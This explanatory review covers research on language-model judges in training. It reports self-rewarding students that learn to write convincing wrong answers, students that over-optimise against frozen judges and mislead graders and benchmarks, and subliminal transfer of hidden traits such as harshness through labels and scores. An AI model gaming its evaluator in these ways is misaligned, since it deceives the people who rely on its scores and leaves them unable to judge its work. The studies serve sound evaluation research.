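Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $f$ was 0.651 and $m$ was about 0.036. Out of 1,000 answers, 209 were right, and the judge accepted about 201 of those and 515 of the 791 wrong ones. It accepted 716 in total, so the gap was 0.507. In the run that Zhou describes in most detail, training raised $f$ to 0.906 while $m$ and the accuracy barely moved, widening the gap to about 0.72. The final gap averaged 0.735 over the three runs. The judge was therefore already unreliable before training, and self-rewarding added less than a third of the final gap.

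The gap is largest when the judge accepts every wrong answer ($f = 1$) and rejects no right ones ($m = 0$), so it can't exceed $1-a$, which is 0.791 here. This bound follows from arithmetic, since no judge can accept more than 100% of the answers, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. In the experiments, training pushed the gap most of the way to the bound when accuracy was low.

Zhou lowered the student's accuracy by switching off its usual reasoning mode and requiring a fixed reply format that held only a final answer and a short trace. When allowed to work through the problems, Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them. The restriction produced many wrong answers on an easily checked task, but few developers would train a model that way.

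The gaps were much smaller for students that were usually right:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54.0% |
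| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

The third row comes from a single run on a harder variant of GSM8K. In that run, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers. A strong student may therefore look safe on average while learning nothing useful from its own verdicts on the hardest problems. With reasoning suppressed, the gap was between 0.53 and 0.64 for students with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, measured on a smaller set of 128 problems. Zhou tested no larger student.

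### The answers changed

The student and its training judge share weights, so the judge might have become more lenient during training, as it did under meta-rewarding. To test this, Zhou froze the original judge and showed it the student's wrong answers from before and after training. On 128 test problems, the number of wrong answers hardly changed, but the share that the frozen judge accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the model with 4 billion parameters, from 44% to 93% for the one with 8 billion, and from 60% to 89% for the one with 14 billion.

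The frozen judge applied the same standard both times, so drift in the judge can't explain the increase. The student had learned to write wrong answers that looked more convincing. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes. They were also shorter on average than before, so longer answers don't explain the increase either.

Keeping a frozen copy as the annotator would therefore probably not have solved the problem. Over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising an annotator's score after quality has stopped improving, also happens with separate, frozen annotators. For example, in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a small student against a frozen judge without suppressing its reasoning. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

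A control run shows that the reward, not DPO itself, caused the inflation in Zhou's experiment. When Zhou chose the pairs by whether the final answer was correct, the gap between approval and accuracy changed by less than 0.01. However, accuracy rose by only 0.03 in this run. Because such short training left little room for improvement, the flat accuracy under the self-judge is weaker evidence than it first appears. This doesn't weaken the evidence from the rise in accepted wrong answers.

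The effect also varies between runs and models. With Gemma-3-12B as both student and training judge, approval rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, which started out as a strict judge of its own answers.

### A panel from three families

If the student had merely learned the quirks of its own judge, judges from other families should have caught the mistakes. Zhou had several models grade the student's wrong answers to the full test set, with these results for one run:

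| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the student's own model | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The wrong answers became more convincing to every judge. The increase was 20 to 25 points for the three Qwen judges, 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama, though Gemma had less room to rise. Some of what the student learned therefore seems to work best on judges from its own family, but much of it also works on the others.

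The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over three runs. It was hardly stricter than Llama alone. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted only 47%. Judges from different families tend to miss the same errors, as they also did in the tests of self-preference.

Using the panel as the training judge made matters worse. The student learned to write answers that all three members would accept. Together they accepted 41% of its wrong answers before training and 73% afterwards. A Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel accepted 56% before and 85% after, while the student's accuracy didn't change. Rewarding agreement among several judges still rewards the mistakes they share.

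### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first tried to fix the judge, Qwen3-4B, by instructing it to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject the student's answer if it was uncertain. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the student's, and counted an answer as accepted only if the two matched. The judge accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers this way, even though it could see the student's answer throughout. Both tests used the trained student's answers to 128 problems.

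If the judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake as the student, so its acceptance rate for wrong answers can't exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so the limit was 7%. The judge told to solve the problem accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, far above that limit, which suggests that it was still mostly following the student's answer.

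The remedy also worked as a training signal. In one version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the student's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The student's accuracy stayed about the same, so it didn't learn to solve more problems, but it stopped learning to write convincing mistakes.

Part of the improvement may come from extra computation rather than independence. The ordinary judge had to return a score and a short explanation within 256 tokens, while in the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems blind could reason for up to 2,048. Zhou doesn't report a test in which both judges had the same token limit.

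The method also depends on a judge that can solve problems the student gets wrong. Zhou's judge and student started with the same weights, but only the judge was allowed to reason. In a more ordinary self-rewarding run, both could reason, and they would be more likely to make the same mistakes. This limit appears in programming tasks where a student with 1.7 billion weights wrote 16 programs for each problem and a judge picked the one it rated highest. When the student judged its own programs, its approval rate exceeded the true pass rate by 59 points, and making it write a solution first increased the gap to 64. For a judge with 8 billion weights, the same step reduced the gap from 38 points to 23.

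An essay or a piece of advice also has no final answer to compare. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a list of criteria or a set of tests instead, but hasn't tried it.

### Late collapse and a few known answers

Self-judging can improve accuracy when the student has more room to improve. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model that initially solved about 30% of GSM8K problems. The student wrote a full solution to each problem, and the researchers then gave the current student the problem and the solution and asked "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability of "Yes", and a variant of GRPO used it to update the student.

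Accuracy passed 90% after a short run and stayed close to that of a student rewarded for correct answers. The result probably differs from Zhou's because this student had more room to improve. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy by about 60 points here and by only 3 in Zhou's control, so even a flawed judge could point this student towards abilities it already had. Rentschler and Roberts also found little difference between using the current student as the judge and using a frozen copy of the starting model.

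Rentschler and Roberts then continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy eventually dropped sharply. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer or using phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". A panel of the current student and frozen Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models gave a smoother reward, but accuracy still collapsed. This agrees with Zhou's panel result, even though Rentschler and Roberts averaged the judges' scores instead of requiring every judge to accept.

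A small number of known answers prevented the collapse. For some training problems, the researchers put the correct answer in the judge's prompt but not in the student's. With known answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable throughout the longer run. With 1%, or about one problem in each batch of 96, it fell only slightly.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness, which is plausible because judge and student share weights. The logarithmic reward may also help explain why so few known answers are enough. Suppose that, without a known answer, an empty phrase raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, which increases the reward by about 0.1. If a known answer shows that the solution is wrong and the probability falls to 0.001, the reward is about 6.9 lower than at 0.99. The researchers didn't divide the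 rewards by their standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, so these large differences kept their full effect on the update. The student also couldn't distinguish problems with a known answer from the rest, so it couldn't limit its empty phrases to the rest.

Stopping when accuracy on held-out problems starts to fall also avoids the collapse, but if training resumes, the student is still rewarded for the same tricks. Either approach requires some answers from outside the student. GSM8K includes an answer for every problem, but for open-ended writing a developer would need people or some other independent check. A developer would then have to decide whether to train the judge on such evidence too, which is how judges with their own training signal work.

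## Training against a fixed judge until its scores mislead

A student can over-optimise even against a frozen, unrelated judge by learning which bad answers score well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a student can be optimised before this happens.

### The 2022 curve

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters, who would have cost too much for so many training runs. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then trained a GPT-3 student with 1.2 billion weights to get high scores from one of the smaller models, which they kept frozen. The frozen model's scores for the student's answers kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell.

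To measure how far the student had moved from its starting point, they used the KL divergence,

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the current student and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ the starting model. This is the log-ratio from DPO, averaged over the answers that the student now writes. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

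$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each set-up.

With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.72, a KL divergence of about 7.4. At $d = 7.39$, a KL divergence of about 55, the student is no better than when it started. In general, the gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is always 2.72 times as large. A developer who watches only the training judge's score can't tell when the student passes the peak.

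Larger judges had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$. In the example, lowering $b$ to 0.4 moves the peak to $d = 4.48$ and raises its height to 1.79. The student's size mattered less, as students with 1.2 and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising the student for drifting from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence.

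The formula can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgement, so the experiment provides no evidence about answers that the gold model scores highly but people don't like.

### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Random noise in the judge's scores can't by itself explain why quality falls. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be 1 point better than average. The student's quality still rises with its score, but only half as much.

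Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike those the judge learned from. For example, a judge may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and the student then writes answers so long that this is no longer true. They also considered students that actively manipulate the judge, but thought their own models were too weak to do this. They warned that the curve might no longer fit once models became capable of it.

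A judge trained on more comparisons can withstand more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the gain in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence the student may use, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of those answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise the limit. With $p = 1$, increasing $M$ from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 10%.

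The predicted dependence on $M$ fitted their experiments well. A reward model with 70 billion weights supplied the labels, and the judges had 0.6 to 4 billion. But the researchers optimised by picking or reweighting sampled answers rather than by training a student's weights. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than picking the best of several answers, so a value of $K$ that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

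### Labels fixed before training

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in offline DPO, even though no judge scores the student's new answers during training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts from a fixed set of preference pairs. They used DPO and two related losses, each with seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

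Win rates rose and then fell as the students moved further from the reference model. With a small β, most of the largest students did best within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest student began to decline almost immediately, and the largest held up best. The 2022 formula fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well.

This happens because the pairs constrain only the answers they contain. When both answers in a pair become less probable, as usually happens in DPO, the probability they lose must go to unrated answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give a small example with three possible answers to one prompt. A is labelled better than B in one pair and worse in another. The loss is lowest when the probabilities of A and B have changed by the same factor, so a student that writes each half the time does as well as one that almost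 always writes C.

### Judges that reason before they score

Liu and colleagues applied the 2022 design to language-model judges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b replaced the gold model and scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. Non-reasoning Qwen3 judges learned to give the same scores directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained with GRPO, which rewarded scores close to those of gpt-oss-120b. The students were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, trained for up to 1,200 steps against a frozen judge.

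With non-reasoning judges, most students eventually got the top score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the one with 14 billion weights didn't prevent the fall. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of drift penalty with that judge, and separately gave it criteria that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt, but neither helped.

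Students trained against reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion weights scored highly with both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b. The scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Judged by those scores alone, larger reasoning judges had solved the problem. (Reasoning judges with 1.7 billion weights only made the decline milder.)

Liu and colleagues inspected 100 examples from the Llama student trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that it had consistently learned to get high scores from judges without serving the user. The instructions to gpt-oss-120b already warned against answers written to get a high score, and several rewordings aimed at this student's answers didn't help.

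The student's answers also scored well on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2. On its creative-writing questions, the student had a style-adjusted win rate of 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, as judged by GPT-4.1. This placed the student, which has 8 billion weights, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's harder technical questions, it scored only 39.1%. Another Llama student, trained against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, also learned to write answers that misled the judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder questions, nearly level with o3's 86.8%.

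This is the manipulation that Gao and colleagues had warned about, and the student was much smaller than the models it misled. It also shows a limit of their design, because a gold model can reveal over-optimisation only if it doesn't overrate the same answers as the training judge.

### How separate the roles were

In the terms used for preference leakage, these training judges inherited from gpt-oss-120b, the final grader. If a judge inherits one of gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses, the student can learn to exploit it during training and benefit again in the final evaluation.

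Further experiments by Liu and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained reasoning judges with GRPO alone, using gpt-oss-120b's scores but not its reasoning. Students trained against those judges got high scores from them but low ones from gpt-oss-120b, the final grader. Using the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, without extra training, gave only a small improvement. Reasoning before scoring was therefore not enough, and the judge also had to learn how gpt-oss-120b reasoned.

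Learning from that reasoning may also have made the judges better at grading, and some of the students' early improvement may have been real. The experiment can't separate the effects of better grading from those of inherited weaknesses, but better grading alone doesn't explain why answers that fail the user received high scores.

GPT-4.1 is only a weak independent check, because OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b. Arena-Hard-V2 also supports Gemini 2.5 as the judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 for its clearer version names. A grader from another company might have been harder to mislead, although Zhou's self-trained student wrote wrong answers that misled judges from three model families.

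Liu and colleagues kept some roles separate. They avoided using a Qwen3 model as the gold judge because the training judges came from that family. But the study had no human ratings, and the researchers discovered the problem only because they read the answers.

### Why agreement on a test set misleads

Before training any students, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 answers. On their scale, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

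| Training judge | Agreement | Students' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

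To get high scores from gpt-oss-120b, a developer who chose the judge by agreement would have picked the 14-billion-parameter judge with written criteria, which failed. Two judges with almost the same agreement, 85.9 and 86.0, led to opposite results.

The test answers came from a pool of other models and stayed the same, whereas training moves the student's answers toward whatever the judge rewards. Suppose judge A makes random mistakes on 15% of answers. Judge B is right about everything except one kind of bad answer, which makes up 1% of the test set and always gets top marks. Judge B looks better on the test, with 99% accuracy against judge A's 85%. But if the student initially writes that kind of answer 1% of the time, about 8% of its groups of eight answers will contain at least one. GRPO then makes such answers more likely, and they can eventually make up most of the student's output.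 The student can't exploit judge A's mistakes, because no feature of an answer predicts them.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which mistakes matter for a simplified student that chooses from a fixed list of unrelated answers. Each answer has a number, its logit, that determines its probability. During training, the logit $z_y$ of answer $y$ changes at the rate

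$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ is its score and $\bar r$ is the student's average score. Overrating a bad answer usually does no harm if its score is still below that average. Overrating a very rare answer also has little effect at first, because its probability multiplies the rate. However, the longer training lasts, the rarer the answer must be for their guarantee to hold, and the requirement tightens exponentially. This may help explain why the students of Liu and colleagues took hundreds of steps to find what worked.

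Some of a judge's mistakes even help the student learn. If a student often writes a mediocre answer and rarely the best one, training against an accurate judge can leave it stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. A judge that scores the mediocre answer too low steers the student away from it.

Shang and colleagues also trained four students with 1 to 3 billion weights against 13 reward models, and used another reward model to measure the true gain. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Ignoring mistakes that are harmless according to the theory usually made accuracy a better predictor of the gain, but still not a reliable one.

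### A result that favours judges without reasoning

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) that judges that answered directly usually trained better students than judges that reasoned. Their gold judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, trained on Reddit votes on short stories. It labelled story pairs for smaller Qwen3 judges, which then trained Qwen3 students with online DPO. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test than the direct judges did. Yet the direct judges produced the student with the higher peak rating in seven of eight comparisons. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two-thirds of head-to-head comparisons.

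A judge can become less useful for training a student even as its accuracy improves. The accuracy of one reasoning judge with 4 billion weights rose from 79.2% after 250 steps of its own training to 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version trained a better student.

The two studies conflict less than they seem. The reasoning judges Raychev and colleagues used were never trained on the gold judge's reasoning, because that judge gave only verdicts. They resemble the judges Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO alone, which also failed. In both studies, the more successful judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's full output, whether that was reasoning and a score or only a verdict. These judges may therefore share more of the gold judge's preferences, including its mistaken ones. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility but don't test it.

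Two results suggest that the gold ratings overstate the direct judges' advantage. When a different Qwen3 model compared the students' best versions on 80 prompts, those trained with direct judges won 42 times, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories by the student trained with a direct judge began with the same line, yet the gold judge still rated that student above its counterpart.

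### Testing the judge on the student's own answers

A static test is more informative when it uses the student's own answers. Wang measured how well judges could distinguish the initial student's correct solutions to mathematics problems from its wrong ones. Across 12 pairings of student and judge, the judges that did better were fooled less by the end of training, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Larger judges within a family were also fooled less. For a student with half a billion weights, Qwen2.5 judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights ended up accepting 99%, 86% and 47% of its wrong answers.

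Even this test did not predict how often the judges would accept wrong answers later in training. Between the start and the later part of training, the share of that student's wrong answers that were accepted rose from 16% to 47% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, from 28% to 76% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, and from 27% to 89% with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge. The Llama and OLMo judges had looked almost equally reliable at the start.

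A developer can instead keep testing the judge while the student trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's scores with an answer key on 25,600 answers that a 1.7-billion-weight student wrote during each run. The judge's average score never exceeded the student's true accuracy. Its probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a standard judge built on the same underlying model. Such monitoring would have revealed the rise in wrong answers accepted by the judge in Wang's runs.

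## Hidden traits passed through labels and scores

An annotator can have traits that are irrelevant to the task, such as a liking for a particular animal or for a harsh tone. If these affect its labels even slightly, training may pass them on to the student, even if none of the answers show them. This differs from over-optimisation, in which the student exploits a judge's mistakes about quality.

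### Subliminal learning

Researchers first saw this kind of transfer in students that imitate a teacher's text. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often than before, although it had never seen the instruction. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and it also occurs when the teacher writes computer code or reasoning instead of numbers.

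The transfer works best when teacher and student start from the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, which affects everything it writes, including the numbers it chooses. A student with the same internals can imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which then affects its answers about animals too. In a different model, the direction that stands for cats affects numbers differently, so the teacher's numbers carry no usable signal.

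In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker than between models with the same base. They used Pythia models with 160 million weights. When teacher and student shared a base model, the student ended up with a stronger preference than every control student in 97% of runs, and the typical gain in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in their starting weights and in the order of their pretraining data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

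The effect is also unreliable within a single model. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tried the original method on four models and got meaningful transfer in one. Transfer also depends on which weights training can change. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student trained on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all its weights, and 87% of the time when it could change only a very small set of added weights.

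### An annotator that only picks the better list

A teacher that writes number lists supplies hundreds of bits per example, while a preference label supplies only one. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether one bit is enough to pass on a hidden trait. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, was given no special instruction and wrote five number lists for each prompt. The annotator was a second copy of the same model, instructed to love cats, lions or pandas.

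The annotator scored each list $y$ by how much the instruction changed its log-probability:

$$\Delta s(y) = \log p(y \mid x, \text{animal instruction}) - \log p(y \mid x, \text{neutral instruction}).$$

The list with the highest $\Delta s$ became the chosen one and the list with the lowest the rejected one. Suppose the instruction raises one list's log-probability from −50.0 to −49.2 and lowers another's from −40.0 to −40.5. The scores are 0.8 and −0.5, so the first list is chosen, even though the annotator gives it a far lower probability under either instruction.

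Magistrali and colleagues trained some students on the chosen lists alone with supervised fine-tuning and others on the pairs with DPO. For each, they also trained a "swapped" student with chosen and rejected reversed. They then asked the students to pick a favourite from five animals and compared the answers with those of a control student, whose annotator had no favourite. These are the shifts in preference for the target animal, in points:

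| Target | Teacher writes the lists | Fine-tuning on chosen lists | Fine-tuning, swapped | DPO | DPO, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +6.52 | +0.90 | −0.32 | +5.47 | −7.87 |
| Lion | +1.40 | +1.98 | −0.28 | +9.51 | −3.73 |
| Panda | +4.64 | +1.04 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −1.07 |

Every shift was in the expected direction. The gap between the normal and swapped students is the best evidence, because they trained on the same pairs and only the labels differed. With DPO, the gap was about 13 points for cats and lions but only 1.4 for pandas. The normal panda student gave pandas a higher probability than the swapped one on only 52% of the questions, where 50% would mean no effect. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the annotator's preference for pandas was weaker to begin with.

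For lions, a one-bit label per pair moved the student more than the teacher's own text did. In the preference leakage experiments, however, labels passed on much less than text. The difference probably comes from how the annotators chose. In the leakage experiments they judged quality, and any bias affected only some of the labels. Here the score subtracts everything the neutral annotator would have produced, so each label reflects only the instruction.

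The researchers also ran a second round, in which the trained students wrote new lists for the same annotator. The claim in the paper's abstract that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds holds only for supervised fine-tuning, where the gap for lions grew from 2.3 to 3.7 points. With DPO, the gap shrank for all three animals, from 13.3 to 8.2 points for cats, 13.2 to 9.6 for lions and 1.4 to 0.2 for pandas.

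### A judge that only gives scores

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Kim and Choi used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B students on their own outputs, scored by a training judge. The judge was the student's own starting model, given a preference for one animal through an instruction or fine-tuning. The students wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.14, under rules that excluded the animals' names. Each list's score was the log-probability the judge gave it. Unlike Magistrali and colleagues, Kim and Choi didn't subtract a neutral judge's score.

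GRPO changes a student's view of animals for many reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite, so Kim and Choi trained students in pairs. Both started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but one judge preferred, say, sloths and the other lemurs. Let $\Delta B$ be the change in the log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur", averaged over 40 questions. The transfer is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\right).$$

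In one set of Llama runs, $\Delta B$ was −0.59 under the sloth judge and −0.77 under the lemur judge, so $S$ was 0.089. Both students' preference for sloths fell, but it fell less under the sloth judge. $S$ can therefore be positive even when training has reduced the student's preference for the judge's animal.

Two students, two ways to create the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals give 48 combinations. Kim and Choi excluded two because the untrained student rarely kept to the format. In 17 of the other 46, they detected transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning about one in twenty positive findings should be false. One more narrowly missed that threshold, at 5.6%. In all 18, the shift was in the judge's direction, and six of these combinations used only numbers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in the other 28, which could mean that there was none or that it was too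 small to detect.

To confirm the cause, they scored every list with both judges and trained on the average, which removes only the part of the score that differs between the judges. In the two cells they tested, $S$ fell from 0.073 to −0.034 and from 0.089 to 0.004. The students still moved about as far from their starting point as they had without averaging.

### Four stages between judge and student

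Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, any of which can fail.

The first is emission, meaning that the trait affects the judge's scores. Kim and Choi found that judges with different favourite animals disagreed more than judges with the same favourite in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges of invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges of numbers differed in how much they favoured large ones. Much of this comes from the animal's name being in the instruction. When Kim and Choi changed "You love" to "You hate", the preferences for larger or smaller numbers mostly stayed the same. In three of six cells, students still moved towards the animal that their judge was told to hate, so "trait" is a loose term for some of what these judges passed on.

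Absorption is the second stage. The judge's favourite lists must be ones that also shift the student's preference when they become more probable. For the first update,

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_{c} d(c)\,k(c),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d(c)$ is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for list $c$, and $k(c)$ measures how strongly a rise in that list's probability favours "sloth" over "lemur". Suppose that $d$ is 0.1 for one list and −0.1 for another, and that $k$ is 3 for the first and 1 for the second. The sum is 0.2, and the student moves towards sloths. If the two values of $k$ were the other way round, the same judge would push the student towards lemurs.

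In the next stage, transfer, these small pushes add up over the 80 updates, often unevenly because the student's lists and the values of $k$ change. Absorption measured before training correlated at about 0.5 with the final transfer across 35 cells, but it couldn't predict which cells would show transfer. A rule based on it was right 57% of the time, while always predicting "no transfer" would have been right 61%.

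The effect on behaviour, the last stage, was small. The average $S$ in the 18 positive cells was 0.035, which changes the ratio of the two names' probabilities by about 7% (a factor of $e^{0.07}$). If one student gave both names 50%, its counterpart would give them 51.7% and 48.3%. Kim and Choi sampled actual answers in 12 cells. The students' choices moved in two of them, by less than one percentage point, and neither result is significant after correction for the 12 tests.

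### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Animal preferences are harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges told that they loved being rude, harsh or persuasive. The paired judges were told that they loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students again wrote only invented words or numbers. Each of the 12 cells had 40 pairs of runs.

At the end of training, six cells showed transfer, four in the judge's direction and two against it. The clearest case was a Qwen student whose judge's trait was a love of harshness. This student gave a higher probability to descriptions of itself as harsh than its counterpart did. In three cells, all with Qwen students, the student's choice of description also shifted towards the judge's trait, by a net one percentage point at most. Kim and Choi call this a safety risk, but the tests measure only how the students describe their own manner,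 not whether they became ruder to users.

### Written verdicts and larger models

Most training judges write a score or name the better answer, but these two experiments mainly used log-probabilities, which capture even tiny preferences. Magistrali and colleagues also tried an annotator that named its choice, though they still read its preference from the probabilities of the two options. When this annotator had only the animal instruction, the normal student gave the target a higher probability than the swapped student did on 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. All three figures are below 50%, the reverse of what trait transfer would produce. With an annotator already fine-tuned to love the animal, the figures were 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats.

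When Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores in each group with ranks, transfer hardly changed in the two cells they tested, which shows that the exact scores aren't necessary. But a ranking still separates lists that are almost equal, while a judge that gives whole numbers from 1 to 10 would give many of them the same score. The trait made up only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect, so rounding might hide it. The students also wrote text with no purpose, and nobody has shown that the effect survives when a judge scores useful answers and most of the differences in its scores reflect quality.

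The students in the two experiments had between 1 and 7 billion weights, so larger students remain untested too. Size alone may not protect them, since Magistrali and colleagues note that Cloud and colleagues had found subliminal learning to be weaker in small open models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student with 35 billion weights became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. Teacher and student were both Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5% after the same kind of training, against 9.3% for its control.

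### Different backbones for annotator and student

For scores, the best evidence on relatedness comes from further runs by Kim and Choi in which they changed only the judge's underlying model:

| Judge's model | Cells trained | Cells with established transfer | Correlation with the signal from the student's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own starting model | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Similar size, other family | 46 | 0 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
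| 8 billion weights, same family | 8 | 0 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| 8 billion weights, other family | 8 | 0 | 0.02 to 0.12 |

The new judges' scores still reflected their favourite animals, but they favoured different lists, as the low correlations show. Their preferences therefore rarely matched what would move the student. Averaged over the 46 cells, with more weight on the more precise ones, $S$ was 0.016 under the student's own model and 0.002 under the other family's, which is compatible with zero.

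The results support using an annotator with a different backbone from the student's. A larger model from the same family may also be different enough, but the evidence for this comes from eight cells. Kim and Choi picked those cells because they had shown transfer before, so transfer would probably have declined somewhat under any new judge.

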